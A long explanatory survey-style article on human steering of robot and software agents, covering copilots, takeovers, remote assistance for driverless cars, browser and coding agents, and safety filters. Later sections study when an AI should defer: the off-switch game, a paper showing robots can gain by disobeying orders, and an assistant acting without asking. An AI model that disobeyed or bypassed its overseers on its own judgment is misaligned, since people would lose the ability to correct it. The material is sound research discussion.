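Tests with simulated players showed that people may need different kinds of help. One simulated player repeated its previous action 85% of the time, as if it had slow reactions. The agent raised this player's success rate from 15% to 29% and cut its crash rate from 75% to 19%. Another player indicated only the direction of the landing site and never used the main engine. This player landed successfully in 46% of attempts when helped by an agent trained with it, but never when helped by an agent trained with the slow player.

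Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the agent, at α = 0.6. The agent had trained first by itself in the game and then on data from each player. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with its help. The agent alone crashed even less but rarely found the right site, so the player's input was essential. Some participants found that the agent was inconsistent and stabilized the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

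Four other people flew a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object the experimenter had chosen. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object to face. With the agent's help, people succeeded significantly more often and crashed less than they did alone. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

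The drone experiment also tested a simpler arrangement than the selection rule implies. The team set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so each command went through unchanged and the agent flew only when the person let go. Participants typically turned the drone to face the object and then left the landing to the agent. This division of work is sensible, but it is closer to taking turns than to having the agent correct the person's commands.

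When the possible goals and the player's behaviour were known, explicit goal inference gave better results in simulation than removing the list of goals and adding the player's raw commands to the observation. The method also handles only a fixed set of separate actions, and each new task requires more training and feedback.

### Small corrections to the person's command

A residual copilot is a network that adds a correction to the person's command:

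a = u + a_r

Here a_r is the correction, or residual. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train the copilot to keep it as small as possible while meeting requirements that apply to any goal, such as not crashing:

minimize the average of ‖a_r‖, subject to J ≥ d

J is the expected total reward for meeting the general requirements, and d is the minimum acceptable level. The person still decides where to go and can change their mind at any time. The correction must stay small because a copilot that only had to avoid collisions could cancel every command and stay still.

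Unlike Reddy and colleagues' method, this one works with continuous commands and needs no feedback about the person's goal. Schaff and Walter trained one copilot only to avoid crashing a simulated spacecraft, and it helped people land between flags and reach targets in the air. They also tested the approach on a simulated quadrotor. Because J is an average, even a copilot that meets the requirement may crash on a particular flight.

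*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real robot arm inserting a peg, threading a nut and meshing gears. These tasks need precision because the parts fit with less than 1 mm to spare. A person can easily move a peg to the hole but has trouble aligning it exactly through a remote interface, so the copilot only needs to make small adjustments.

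Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than a person could provide, so Sha and colleagues trained the copilot in simulation with a stand-in for the operator, built from less than five minutes of real recordings. The stand-in finds the commands recorded in situations closest to the current one, chooses one of them and replays the short sequence that followed, with small random changes for variety. This keeps its commands close to those a person actually gave. A network trained to imitate the operator would need more data and could behave strangely when the copilot moved the arm somewhere new.

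In a study with 16 people, the copilot helped the 12 novices succeed more often and the four experienced operators work faster, and participants reported a lower workload. But the novices did the gear and peg tasks while the experienced operators threaded the nut, so the different benefits may come from the tasks as much as from the operators' skill.

The copilot doesn't explicitly infer the person's goal. It also needs less information about their intention, because its training rewarded success at a particular assembly task and so built in a goal. This works well on a production line but would be a problem if the operator wanted to take the peg somewhere else.

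### People who adapt to the assistant

Most of these methods assume that people give the same commands with assistance as without it. Javdani and colleagues' model treats each command as if the person were moving the arm alone. But if the person wants the left cup and the assistance moves the arm too far left, they push right to correct it, and the program counts this as evidence for the right cup.

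People can also adapt by doing less, as some did in the grasping study. This could be a problem for a system that learns from its users. Jonnavittula and Losey's method adds the person's commands to the training data after each session, and the decoder learns to reproduce them. If someone lets go of the joystick because the robot is doing well, the decoder could learn to do nothing at that point. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their method doesn't account for people changing their behaviour as the robot improves, but they don't discuss this particular effect.

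Sha and colleagues' stand-in has a similar weakness. It replays commands from people working without the copilot, so the copilot never trains with an operator who has come to rely on it. A person who learns that the copilot will align the peg may start to approach the hole more carelessly than anyone did in the recordings.

A method by Nikolaidis and colleagues models people's adaptation to the robot directly by estimating, during use, how willing a person is to change their goal in response to it. Javdani and colleagues consider this method more general than their own but too computationally demanding for continuous movements.

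### Rewards that don't match intent

Even if the program identifies the right object, it may not help in the way the person wants. The cost function in the grasping study depended mainly on the distance to a suitable grasp and did not include collisions. Javdani and colleagues examined the movements of one participant who preferred blending, and found that this person sometimes opposed the assistance even when the researchers recalculated it with the true goal. Better goal inference would not have resolved that disagreement, because the cost function did not match how the person did the task.

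Reddy and colleagues' general reward has the same problem. Penalties for speed and tilt help prevent crashes, but they also favour a slow descent, which some players complained about. Feedback at the end of a round can only partly correct this, because it records whether the landing succeeded, not whether the player liked the route.

Keeping corrections small reduces the need to describe the person's wishes in a reward, but the size of a correction only roughly measures how much it matters. When a hand is heading almost straight for a jug, a slight correction can decide whether it passes on the left or the right. A copilot trained only to avoid collisions would choose whichever side needs the smaller correction, even if the person's cup is on the other side.

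## Taking over, interrupting and handing back

Blending and goal inference keep the policy involved while the person steers. A takeover suspends the policy, so no program has to combine two commands or infer the person's goal. The difficult parts are switching control from the agent to the person and back.

### Who starts a takeover, and how it ends

Either side can start one. When the person does, as with the gamepad in SAPS, they have to notice the problem themselves. When the agent does, its software needs a rule for when to ask. A simple rule compares two costs:

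ask if p × C_error > C_ask

Here p is the estimated probability that the next action is wrong, C_error is the loss from that mistake, and C_ask is the loss from interrupting the person. Suppose a web agent is 90% sure that it has found the right flight. If a wrong click opens the wrong page and wastes ten seconds, the expected loss is one second, less than a person would need to answer a question. If a wrong click buys a non-refundable $400 ticket, the expected loss is $40, and asking is clearly worthwhile.

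The rule is only as reliable as p. An arm that reaches for the empty right side of the table may score as certain on every measure its software computes, in which case it never requests help. Many systems let either the agent or the person start a takeover, because the agent won't flag mistakes made with high confidence and the person may not notice every mistake.

What the agent does while it waits for an answer depends on the task. A robot arm can usually hold still, and a web agent can leave the page open. A truck on a freeway can't safely stop in its lane, so it needs a manoeuvre it can complete without an answer.

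Control may return to the policy when the person lets go of the stick, presses a button or reaches a time limit. The scene has changed by then, so the policy has to start from a new observation and discard the rest of any action chunk it computed before the takeover. Otherwise, a robot arm could resume the movement the person stopped. A software agent also needs a record of what the person did, because a web page rarely shows how it got into its current state.

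### A timing budget

A takeover uses up time in three stages:

time needed = notice + understand + act

An intervention works only if the person's total response time is shorter than the time left before the mistake becomes irreversible. Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 10 cm per second towards a jug 20 cm away, so it will hit the jug in two seconds. If the person needs 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.7 to decide which way to steer and 0.3 to move the stick, the command arrives with 0.2 seconds to spare. At 15 cm per second, the hand hits the jug almost half a second before the command arrives.

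Most of the evidence on these times comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. A car travels 42 m in that time at 35 mph and 84 m at 70 mph. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or another device, or doing something else they had to look at. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

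Designers need to allow more than 2.7 seconds, because that is an average and the drivers who take longer are the most likely to crash. A first touch of the brake or the wheel also doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation, since people can grab the wheel before working out what is happening.

A remote driver has a further delay, because the camera image has to reach the driver and the command has to travel back to the car. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds, a car at 35 mph covers almost 5 m before the command can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly.

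### Advice that a driverless car may reject

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks mostly avoid this problem by not letting remote workers drive. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of these companies to ask what their remote workers do. At a Senate hearing the next day, a Waymo official revealed that some of its remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

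The replies describe remote assistance. In Waymo's version, the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, and sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

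According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car stays in control while it waits. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before the assistant replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi can pull over without a connection.

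The table combines the companies' letters with figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collected in follow-up questions.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
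| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path; in rare cases, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene, so outsiders can't calculate an intervention rate. This also makes Waymo's statement about the "vast majority" of requests hard to assess. If the software sends requests very often, most could resolve themselves and the rest could still number thousands a day.

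Markey's office treats the delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. But that research concerns people steering remotely, and the office acknowledges that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for advice. When a car is waiting at a roadblock, a quarter of a second hardly matters. Delay would matter more if the scene changed before the answer arrived, which is why the companies emphasize that the software checks each suggestion again before acting.

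### The limits of a veto

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows what this check can miss. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car's software sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while students were boarding, but didn't hit anyone.

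Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified, because the ability to reject advice offers much less protection when the assistant is wrong about something the vehicle couldn't determine itself. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can reject it because the vehicle's sensors detect the cyclist. Here the software sent the question because it couldn't determine the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

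Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driving licence, which the office also asks about, seems likely to explain the error. The bus was standing still, and the office's findings link the missing US licences to Waymo's workers overseas. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so misjudging or ignoring its signals was not unusual that morning.

Remote advice was probably only part of the problem. In December 2025, Waymo had told regulators about a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after reports of its cars passing school buses. Regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

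Remote workers are also useful when no urgent driving decision is needed. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance adds a fourth item to the timing budget, the wait for an available assistant. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

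Suppose an assistant needs 20 seconds to answer each request. Seventy assistants can then answer 210 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send a request every 20 minutes, 150 requests arrive each minute and there is hardly any queue. If the cars send requests twice as often, 300 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 90 a minute. A system with ample capacity on a normal day can therefore fall behind quickly when something affects many cars at once.

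Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes a passage from the company's post in which Waymo says the surge in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Some cars blocked others, which made the resulting gridlock harder to clear.

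Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software also affects operations, because its threshold for asking for help determines how many people the company needs. A cautious threshold that makes sense for one car can overload the service when thousands of traffic lights go dark.

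### Remote driving at walking pace

Tesla is the only company in the table whose remote workers may drive the car in ordinary service. According to Tesla's letter, they do this only after all other options have failed. The worker can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits the speed to 10 mph. This limit reduces how far the car travels during the communication delay. If the image and the command together take 300 milliseconds, the car moves 1.3 m at 10 mph, compared with 4.7 m at 35 mph.

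Cars under remote control have crashed even at low speeds. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that the website Electrek analyzed Tesla's reports to regulators and found five collisions after a remote worker had taken control. One car hit a metal fence at 8 mph and another a construction barrier at 9 mph. Two others, in August 2026, hit a parked car and a dumpster at about 1 mph or less.

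These cases suggest that a remote view makes it hard to judge small distances, which workers need to do to free a car from a tight spot. They don't show that remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the car to its software, because Tesla doesn't disclose how many remote takeovers ended without a collision, and workers take control only where the software has already got stuck.

### Pausing an agent that uses a browser

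A software agent usually gives people more time to step in than a robot does, because it can pause safely and a person can often read its next step before it happens. *Magentic-UI*, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, takes advantage of this by offering several ways to intervene.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the system first writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. For example, if someone asks for a charger for a Microsoft laptop, the plan may begin with a search on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger can change that step before the agent starts.

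During the task, the user can pause the agent, type a correction, or take control immediately by clicking in the agent's browser. The system also asks for approval of high-stakes actions. In the notation used for robots, editing the plan changes g, refusing approval blocks a, and using the browser replaces a with u.

The agent can also hand a step to the user. Mozannar and colleagues instruct it to do so only for clarification or help, and only after the system's other agents have failed. They chose this instruction through informal testing, because no data set records the right moment to interrupt someone. The rule keeps interruptions rare, but it depends on the agents detecting their own failures.

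*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension whose agent proposes one step at a time. The agent highlights the element it is about to click and explains why, then goes ahead if the user does nothing for five seconds. The user can instead reject or pause the action, do as many steps as they like by hand, and press a button to resume the agent. While the user is in control, the extension records their clicks and typing, and a language model translates the recording into the agent's own list of actions. The agent therefore receives a history that includes the user's corrections.

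The researchers tested this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, with two language models from 2024.

| Who does the task | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

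With GPT-4o, the person did only 15.2% of the steps and success almost doubled. The advantage of six percentage points over a person working alone is much less certain, because the only users were three of the paper's authors and six points on 27 tasks is fewer than two tasks. With the weaker model, the person did nearly half the steps and the pair still did slightly worse than a person alone.

Counting steps may also overstate the saving. The person saved almost nine steps per task but had to check more than six proposed ones. If they waited the full five seconds each time, checking would take about half a minute per task. The paper doesn't report how long the tasks took.

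The results also show that people don't always hand control back. The agent completed the final step in 52% of all tasks, so the person took that step in the other 43% that succeeded. This may be sensible, because once someone has found the right page, pressing the last button can be quicker than resuming the agent and checking what it does.

CowPilot goes ahead with an action if the person doesn't respond within five seconds, whereas Magentic-UI's approval step waits for an answer. Going ahead is a reasonable default for opening a menu but a poor one for sending a payment, where waiting does little harm and a mistake may be permanent.

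### How people interrupt coding agents

CowPilot's users were researchers testing their own system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines everyday use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, mainly from late 2025 and early 2026. The user approves each action by default but can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent when necessary.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

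The two trends fit together, because people who approve every action can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in as it works. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the person was paying attention at that moment, and the study doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

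Users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had changed their mind about the requirements (5%).

The agent also stops by itself. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic notes that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations by hand.

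Takeover timing matters here too, even though nothing physically moves. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Someone who returns after 45 minutes may notice an error quickly but spend most of the takeover time budget understanding what led to it.

The programmer Simon Willison argues that people who have to approve an agent's actions every few steps won't behave safely. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the actions, although the software still lets some harmful ones through.

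### Turning takeovers into training data

A takeover also produces a record of what a person did in a situation that the policy handled badly. These records are valuable because ordinary demonstrations rarely include such situations. A skilled demonstrator seldom knocks a cup sideways, for example, so the data contains few examples of how to recover. When the trained policy makes a small mistake, it reaches a state that wasn't in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

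Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it always recovers immediately, it makes one bad step per run on average. If it never recovers after the first mistake, it makes about 37. In the worst case, the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the task's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The policy acts, an expert records the action they would have taken in each state it reached, and engineers add these actions to the training data and retrain the policy. After several rounds, the data covers the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

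This is awkward for human experts. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and it is difficult to name the right steering angle for a car that someone else is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the expert real control:

1. The policy drives while the expert watches.
2. When the expert sees it heading into trouble, they take over and bring the car back to a safe state.
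3. The system adds the expert's observations and actions from the takeover to the training data.
4. Engineers retrain the policy and start again.

HG-DAgger also trains several networks and records how much they disagree when the expert takes over. This disagreement gives an estimate of where the policy is unsafe, which could later be used to decide when to ask for help.

Imitating takeovers alone can't make the policy much better than the person. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with rewards. The robot starts with a few demonstrations, then practises on the real task while a person takes over when it gets stuck. Reinforcement learning uses both the person's corrections and the robot's own attempts, so the policy can move away from the person's technique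 if another earns more reward.

HIL-SERL reached nearly perfect success on tasks such as precise assembly and two-arm coordination after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Its policies succeeded on average twice as often as policies trained by imitation, and moved 1.8 times as fast. But each policy learned one task in one setting, with a person standing by throughout.

Corrections can also serve as training data for policies that people steer less directly. Zou and colleagues retrained their policy on runs that people had guided with drawings, and Ou and colleagues suggest training web agents on CowPilot's logs.

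All these methods learn only from what people notice. If a robot grips a glass slightly too hard and nothing breaks, nobody takes over, and the policy receives no correction. If engineers also train the policy on the uncorrected parts of a run as examples of good behaviour, they reinforce the excessive grip. A reward helps only if it measures the problem, and a reward for moving the glass to the shelf does not measure grip force.

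Late takeovers cause a related gap. A person typically steps in a second or two after the policy has gone wrong, so the recording shows how to escape the bad state but not how to avoid it. People also make mistakes. If engineers used the Austin assistant's "No" as a training label, the driving software would learn to ignore a school bus's signals without requesting human help.

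## The safety and trust arguments for human steering

A policy can fail without warning in a situation its training didn't cover, so a person who can step in seems an obvious safeguard. The argument has three premises:

1. Some situations that a policy meets in use will be out of distribution, and it may fail in them.
2. A person often has information that the policy lacks.
3. The person will notice the failure in time and give a useful command.

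If all three hold, a policy with a person at the controls is safer than the same policy alone. The cream-cheese test, in which an expert's corrections rescued most of π0.5's failures, supports the first two. But that expert was watching a single robot and had good reason to expect it to fail. Those conditions differ greatly from supervising a mostly reliable robot for a whole shift.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

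During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that radar operators lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes. He imitated their work by having people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and press a button whenever its pointer, which normally moved in small, regular jumps, made a double jump. Their accuracy fell noticeably after about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes how people detect fewer targets and react more slowly the longer they watch.

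In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applies this finding to industrial control rooms. She argues that nobody can reliably watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Watching, a job Bainbridge calls "very boring but very responsible", also erodes the skills a person needs to intervene. She notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have this knowledge and may not have practised for months. The fault will probably also require unusual actions, so the person needs more skill than usual.

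The problem can get worse as the machine improves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes research showing that operators pay less attention to a reliable system and are less prepared to intervene when it fails. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its tasks and an alert supervisor catches nine failures out of ten, so 1% of tasks still fail. Engineers then improve the robot until it fails in only 1% of tasks, but the supervisor gets bored and catches only four failures out of ten. Now 0.6% of tasks fail, so a 90% reduction in the robot's failure rate has reduced the combined failure rate by only 40%.

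Staying active doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents on tasks involving code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

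Defenders of human oversight can reply that organisations can measure attention and design for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people review an agent's work faster and faster while approving just as much of it. It also suggests planting test errors, called "canaries", and treating missed ones as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors could have the same effect unless reviewers know that some errors are tests.

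Steering may help, since Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' user study were active, but their trials were far too short to reveal a decline in vigilance. The expert who helped π0.5 with tasks it could usually do alone gave input much less often. The safety argument is therefore strongest for a policy that still needs frequent help, and much weaker for one that fails once a month without warning.

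### Why an agent should defer

A second argument for steering is that people rarely specify everything they want, so an agent may pursue its objective competently and still do harm. A person's command is evidence about what they want. An agent meant to serve that person should therefore let the command change its plan.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this argument into a simple game. A robot is considering an action that has value U for a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. If the person always chooses correctly, the expected value of waiting is:

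E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting immediately and switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better if U could turn out either positive or negative.

Suppose a robot is about to throw away some papers. It calculates a 75% chance that they are rubbish, which would make the action worth +4, and a 25% chance that its user needs them, which would make it worth −4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. If the robot waits for the user to decide, and the user always chooses correctly, the expected value is 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the user stops the robot from throwing away papers they need.

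Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e:

value of waiting = 3(1 − e) − e = 3 − 4e

Acting immediately is worth 2. Waiting is worth 2.6 when e is 10%, 2 when e is 25%, and 1.4 when e is 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is worse than acting once the person is wrong more often than the robot's own plan. If the robot assigned a 95% probability to the papers being rubbish, waiting would lose its advantage at an error rate of 5%.

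Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 2, the person is wrong 38% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but only 12% of the time when it is worth +4 or −4. Deference therefore looks most attractive for important decisions. The assumption that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher is less convincing for robots, because someone with two seconds to stop a robot arm may well make more.

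Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the person. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When obedience costs something

An off switch offers only two choices, but a person who steers can usually give many different commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and uses these orders to estimate what the person values. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with one that always obeys.

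A robot's autonomy advantage is how much better it does than a robot that always obeys, so it can gain one only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of a person's preferences will do better on average than an obedient one if its model of the person is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns from their orders.

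The result depends heavily on the model being correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, as it made the robot more obedient than necessary but still let it eventually gain the full advantage. Jonnavittula and Losey's physical robot arm had the same kind of problem when it pulled towards a notepad because the drawer wasn't on its list of goals.

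Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its estimate. For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the person. With the right model, this action should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the model probably can't explain the person's orders, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience for now.

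These results don't predict what π0.5 will do, because it doesn't calculate the value of deferring. A program outside the network sets how much weight the person's command gets. The theory is still useful to whoever writes that program, since it compares how often the person and the policy are likely to be wrong. Questions about incentives to avoid shutdown apply more directly to agents that plan towards an objective.

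### Different knowledge on each side

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The table shows the value of running the code for each of the four combinations, which are equally likely. Not running it is worth zero.

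| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person has to decide knowing only the computer's version. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average value of acting is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value of always asking is therefore (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

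The pair can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and requests permission only for the newer code. The expected value is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person who shares all of the assistant's goals would get a better result from an assistant that sometimes acts without asking them.

Telling the person which code the assistant has would let them approve only the two matching combinations, for an expected value of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. But they also construct cases in which limited communication, or giving the person more information, makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. A request for approval should therefore include the facts the decision depends on, which "run this code?" does not.

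### Does access to internal signals justify trust?

Steering through activations suggests a third argument. A person who can find the internal signal that makes a policy brake or turn understands part of how the policy works. They can then predict its behaviour better, and a predictable policy deserves more trust.

The argument is weakest where it moves from changing a policy's behaviour to understanding it. Anyone who relied on the names of Ahmed and colleagues' features in π0.5 would have predicted movement in the wrong direction. Slowing a car by setting one unit to an extreme value may also reveal little about why the car normally brakes.

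A signal may also have a different effect in a new situation, as Mini and colleagues' cheese vector did in most other mazes. Li and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for Policy Dissection.

People can have good reason to trust controls they don't understand. Most drivers, for example, trust their brakes but can't explain how they work. That trust comes from repeated tests under realistic conditions rather than from access to internal signals, and it extends only to conditions similar to those in the tests.

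According to earlier research reported in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is appropriate when a system's trustworthiness causes it. A slider labelled "caution" could make people feel safer even if it had no effect on the robot. Researchers could test for this by secretly disconnecting the slider for some participants. If those participants trusted the robot as much as the others did, the slider's effect on the robot wouldn't be what caused their trust.

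### What a safety filter can guarantee

A safety filter checks each command just before the machine carries it out and changes any that would make a failure unavoidable, without anyone having to understand the policy's activations. It can check commands from a person, a policy or a blend of the two, so it can also catch an unsafe command produced by averaging two safe ones.

The filter relies on a set of safe states. A state is safe if at least one course of action from there avoids failure indefinitely. A car 5 m from the edge of a track may be safe at 30 km/h but not at 200 km/h, because it can no longer turn or stop in time.

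Let V(x) be the smallest margin that would ever remain if the car drove as safely as possible from state x onwards. If V(x) is negative, a failure is already unavoidable. Let Q(x, u) be the same quantity if the car first carries out command u and then drives as safely as possible. The filter solves:

choose the u closest to the person's command, subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

The second part is a control barrier condition, which limits how much of the remaining safety margin V a single command can use. Each command must preserve at least a fraction γ of the margin, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If V is 2 m and γ is 0.7, the next command must preserve at least 1.4 m. If the margin falls to 1.4 m, the following command must preserve at least 0.98 m. The margin can approach zero but never go below it. The filter always has an acceptable command, because the safest one preserves the whole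 margin.

In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues built such a filter for Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever was smaller. A neural network learned Q from 12.8 million simulation steps, which took over three weeks. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their steering, throttle or braking.

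The team compared the new filter with a last-resort filter that used the same learned values. The last-resort filter did nothing until the estimated margin reached zero, then overrode the driver with the action it calculated to be safest. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the new filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with neither. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their assigned condition and another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the team told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance, to account for a placebo effect.

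Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The new filter changed their input more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7%), but the average change was smaller (0.184, compared with 0.305, with each of the three controls running from −1 to 1). Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than unassisted drivers. They were also more satisfied than either other group. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much control it takes away.

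The new filter was not significantly safer than the last-resort filter and didn't significantly reduce collisions with the other car. According to Oh and colleagues, they couldn't guarantee protection against an opponent that deliberately swerves into the driver, because the filter would then have to prevent all overtaking.

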